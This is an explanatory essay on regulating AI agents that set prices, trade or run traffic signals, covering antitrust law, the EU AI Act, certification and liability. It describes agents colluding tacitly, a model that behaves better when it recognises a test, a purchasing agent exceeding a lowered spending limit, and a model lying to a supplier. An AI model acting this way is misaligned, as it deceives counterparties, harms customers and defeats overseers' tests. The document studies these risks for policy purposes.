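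Suppose two shops separately buy access to the same language model and have it set prices using each other's public prices. The model might well count as a common pricing algorithm under the broad definition in California's AB 325. But the shops have not broken this law unless they agreed to use the model that way or somebody coerced them. The law does not cover a shop that builds its own pricing tool, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. For this reason, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that AB 325 may add little to what the state already prohibited.

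The procedural change may matter more. A complaint under California's antitrust law now has to make an agreement plausible, but it does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This helps plaintiffs who can see that prices moved together but don't yet know why. If their case survives the first stage, they can usually demand internal documents, which for a pricing agent could include its instructions and logs. It isn't yet clear whether federal courts hearing California claims will apply the easier standard, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

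New York went further for housing and banned building owners from setting rents with software such as RealPage's. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan has blocked the law for now. The judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to win its argument that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. The finding is preliminary and hesitant, but it suggests that US states may find it easier to regulate what firms do with a recommended price than to ban the recommendation.

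### What must an operator show before deployment?

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes its strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider must assess the system's risks, test and document it, and design it to keep logs and let a person interrupt it. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so operators would need to check the current text for the date that applies.

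It is unclear whether a learned traffic signal counts as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or property but that the infrastructure can function without. This fits software that blocks conflicting green lights better than it fits an agent that chooses how long each green lasts, but the Act's formal definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people. Engineers can reduce the problem by separating safety checks from the agent's choices, as they did on Interstate 24, where simple software removes any speed limit that would break the rules. An inspector can then check that software thoroughly without predicting everything the learning agent might choose.

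An agent that sets prices for an ordinary shop is not on the high-risk list. The list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but nothing about retail competition.

Trading firms already have stricter duties. EU rules in force since January 2018 require a firm to test a trading algorithm before using it. The tests must check, among other things, whether the algorithm works in stressed markets and whether it would contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also monitor its trading in real time and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and exchanges must be able to halt trading. In the United States, a 2010 rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach it.

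Regulators have enforced the US rule. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million the following year for inadequate controls, and did not have to prove any intent to cause harm.

These duties are much better suited to a faulty program than to a group of agents that work as intended. A firm can test whether its own algorithm floods the market with orders, but it can't easily test whether the algorithm will learn to hold back alongside competitors' algorithms, because it doesn't have copies of them.

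### Should agents need a certificate to make market decisions?

A stricter approach would allow an agent to set prices or trade only after an independent body had certified it. The economist Joseph Harrington suggested a basis for this in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), which proposes prohibiting certain pricing algorithms even when their owners have made no agreement. An investigator could test an algorithm by feeding it different price histories and observing how it responded.

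The examiner would need to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since a competitive seller also cuts its price when its rival does. In the two-seller example, the price that earns the most on the day falls from 4.375 to 4 when the rival cuts from 5.5 to 4, so a price cut alone doesn't prove punishment. Charging 5.5 while the rival does the same is more suspicious, because the agent is giving up profit it could have made that day. In a simulator, the examiner knows the demand formula and can calculate the lost profit, which is an advantage over investigating a live market.

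Cost is a weak objection to testing. The 29 games needed to detect an occasional cartel would cost about $14,000 if each cost the same as a solo simulated year with Claude Opus 5.5, although games with several agents would cost more. A large retailer could easily afford to test each new version, and small shops could share the cost by using the same certified product.

The stronger objection is that a certificate might not apply to the agent a firm runs. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit must cover more than the prompt and the underlying model, because other deployment choices also affect prices. A certificate would therefore have to cover the whole set-up, and would lapse whenever the owner changed how much price history the agent received. The agent would also face different competitors in the market than in the test, and a model that recognised the test might behave better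 during it than in the market.

If only a few products passed, certification could also make firms' agents more alike, and so more likely to fail together. On balance, a certificate makes sense for narrow, fixed functions, such as a cap on orders or a block on unsafe signals. For a language model that sets prices, passing a test is useful evidence, but it shouldn't protect the owner from later liability.

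### Who is responsible when agents of several owners interact?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August, is the most detailed treatment of this question. It sorts deployments by how much common authority exists over the agents, into singular governance, federated governance and open environments.

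| | One owner | Several owners, shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A firm's own claims-processing agents | Sellers' agents in one marketplace | Agents that meet strangers on the open web |
| Who can act | The owner | Each owner, plus whoever runs the shared system | Each owner, plus any public services that others choose to use |
| Typical controls | Logs, named owners, shutdown of every sub-agent | Binding terms, signed records, quotas, delays, trading halts | Narrow permissions, and treating every stranger as untrustworthy |

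When the agents share one owner, overseeing them is mostly ordinary management. Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity and a named person who answers for it. An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions needed for that task, and when someone shuts it down, the shutdown must reach every agent it started. Reid and colleagues also want owners to test the people who review the agents' decisions. An owner can insert known errors into the decisions awaiting approval, count how many the reviewers catch, and slow the agents down if the reviewers can't keep up.

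When agents have different owners, an order can go wrong even though both agents followed their instructions and neither is faulty. In one of the Australian examples, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Reid and colleagues recommend that the owners agree beforehand on what such terms mean and how to settle disputes.

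In another example, a purchasing agent has permission to spend $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to pay more than the new limit. The seller had no way of knowing about the change, so the owner may well have to honour the deal. A final check before payment, or a cooling-off period, would have prevented the loss and cost less than a lawsuit to recover it.

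The shared rules against collusion have to be compulsory because the agents' owners profit from colluding. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace should require its sellers to monitor their agents and share the results, and that it should itself watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. But the marketplace may have little reason to look closely. In the two-seller example, total sales are worth 48 a day at the competitive price (12 units at 4) and 49.50 at the collusive one (9 units at 5.5). A marketplace that charges a percentage commission would earn slightly more from collusion, so a public authority would need access to the same price data.

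In open environments, it may be impossible even to find an agent's owner. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. No organisation has the standing to issue or cancel identities for all agents. It is also unclear who could lawfully order a halt across several platforms at once. Until that changes, a business can protect itself by giving its agent few permissions, but this also makes the agent less useful.

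A firm can become part of a multi-owner system without noticing. For example, customer-service software designed for people becomes part of such a system as soon as a customer sends an agent to deal with it.

### When no single agent caused the harm

Reid and colleagues distinguish failures with incomplete records, failures with complete records but a decisive step that is hard to find, and failures with no decisive step. Better logs help with the first two but can't help with the last.

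The overloaded server described earlier failed without any single decisive step. Suppose its 100 agents, each sending 10 requests a second against a total limit of 500, all have different owners, and the failure costs the server's users $100,000. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If any one agent had been absent, the other 99 would still have sent 990 requests a second and brought the server down, so no owner would be liable under that test.

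Dividing the bill by traffic would work better. Each owner would pay $1,000, but an owner who halved its traffic would be responsible for 5 of 995 requests and would pay about $503, saving $497. If halving the traffic costs $400, every owner has a reason to do it, and the server can handle the load once they all have. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar idea in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). It let a woman harmed by a drug recover from its manufacturers according to their market shares, because nobody could tell which firm had made the pills in question. But courts have applied that rule sparingly, and it can't be applied to traffic when the logs don't record who sent what.

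An agent's owner and the model's developer also have to share responsibility. The owner chooses the goal, the permissions and the monitoring, while the developer chooses the training. Anthropic found that particular training had contributed to dishonesty in one of its models, a problem that no shop using the model could have discovered or corrected. Developers would have too little reason to fix such problems if owners paid for all the harm. But making developers pay for all of it would let owners give their agents reckless goals without paying for the results.

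A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it could help someone hurt at a junction because of defective software. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help customers who overpaid or a supplier deceived by a purchasing agent.

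The draft SAFE AI Act in the United States would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The deceived supplier might have a claim under this clause if the owner had only asked for higher profits and the model had lied without being told to. The claim would be less clear if the owner had hinted that lying was acceptable, because the lie might then count as intended. The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and Congress has not passed it or either of the other two major proposals on frontier AI.

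### Who chooses the reward?

Liability rules deal mostly with agents that do something they shouldn't. A traffic signal can also harm people by doing exactly what the city rewarded. Suppose 900 vehicles an hour come from the north of a city and 100 from the south, and the signals can follow either of two plans:

| | Delay per vehicle, north | Delay per vehicle, south | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
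| Plan A | 20 seconds | 120 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Plan B | 30 seconds | 50 seconds | 32 seconds |

An agent rewarded for low average delay chooses plan A, under which drivers from the south wait 70 seconds longer than under plan B and drivers from the north wait 10 seconds less. If the reward counted each second of delay in the south as 1.3 seconds, the agent would choose plan B (the exact tipping point is 9/7). Pedestrians have a weight of zero because nobody included them in the reward.

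Engineers can calculate the consequences of each weight, but they have no special authority to decide whose time matters more. An elected council should make that decision, ideally by choosing between plans whose effects it can see. It could also set a limit that applies regardless of the average, such as a maximum wait of 60 seconds from any direction. Plan A would exceed that limit. Residents could understand the limit without knowing how the agent works.

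To object effectively, residents need to know how the system affects them, so the city would have to publish delays for each district, including delays to pedestrians, from before and after the change. It should also name an official who must answer complaints by a fixed date, and keep the old signal plan ready in case the council decides to restore it. Residents in many countries can already go to court, but judges mostly ask whether the authority followed the proper procedure and seldom reconsider how it balanced one district against another.

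The AI Act offers little help here. It requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk system, and it gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but both provisions exempt the category that includes road traffic. A city that treats its traffic signals as ordinary engineering may therefore never have to explain why traffic waits longer in the southern district.

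### New rules or existing law

People who think existing law is enough can cite two examples. Renters obtained nearly $360 million under antitrust statutes that don't mention AI, and Knight Capital paid for its software's mistakes under a rule that covers both human and automated traders. New laws have done less so far. California's may largely duplicate existing law, and a court has blocked New York's. Detailed rules about today's models could also be outdated before anyone can enforce them.

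This argument is convincing when one firm is responsible or a supplier connects the competitors. It is much weaker when independent agents keep prices high by watching one another. The landlords who used RealPage had contracts that lawyers could find, but two sellers with different software and no contact might overcharge customers just as much without doing anything a court could call an agreement.

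An outright ban on high prices would bring back the difficulty that led courts to look for agreements. A power like Germany's is a better model because it lets an authority change market conditions without finding anyone guilty. The authority could limit how much of competitors' data an agent receives, or require a delay before a seller may respond to a price cut. These remedies can also do harm, since slower responses can delay honest price cuts, so the authority should need good evidence that prices are well above the competitive level before acting.

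Reading an agent's stated reasons cannot rule out collusion. Keppo and colleagues argue that enforcement should focus on prices, as it does with human executives, whose private reasoning nobody can verify either. They also suggest that authorities reviewing a merger ask whether it would give competing agents more similar objectives. If one investor bought several rival sellers and had all their agents give future profits the same weight, the agents might keep prices high more easily, even if each seller kept its own software. A merger review would let the authority act before customers overpaid, without having to prove that the agents had agreed on anything.
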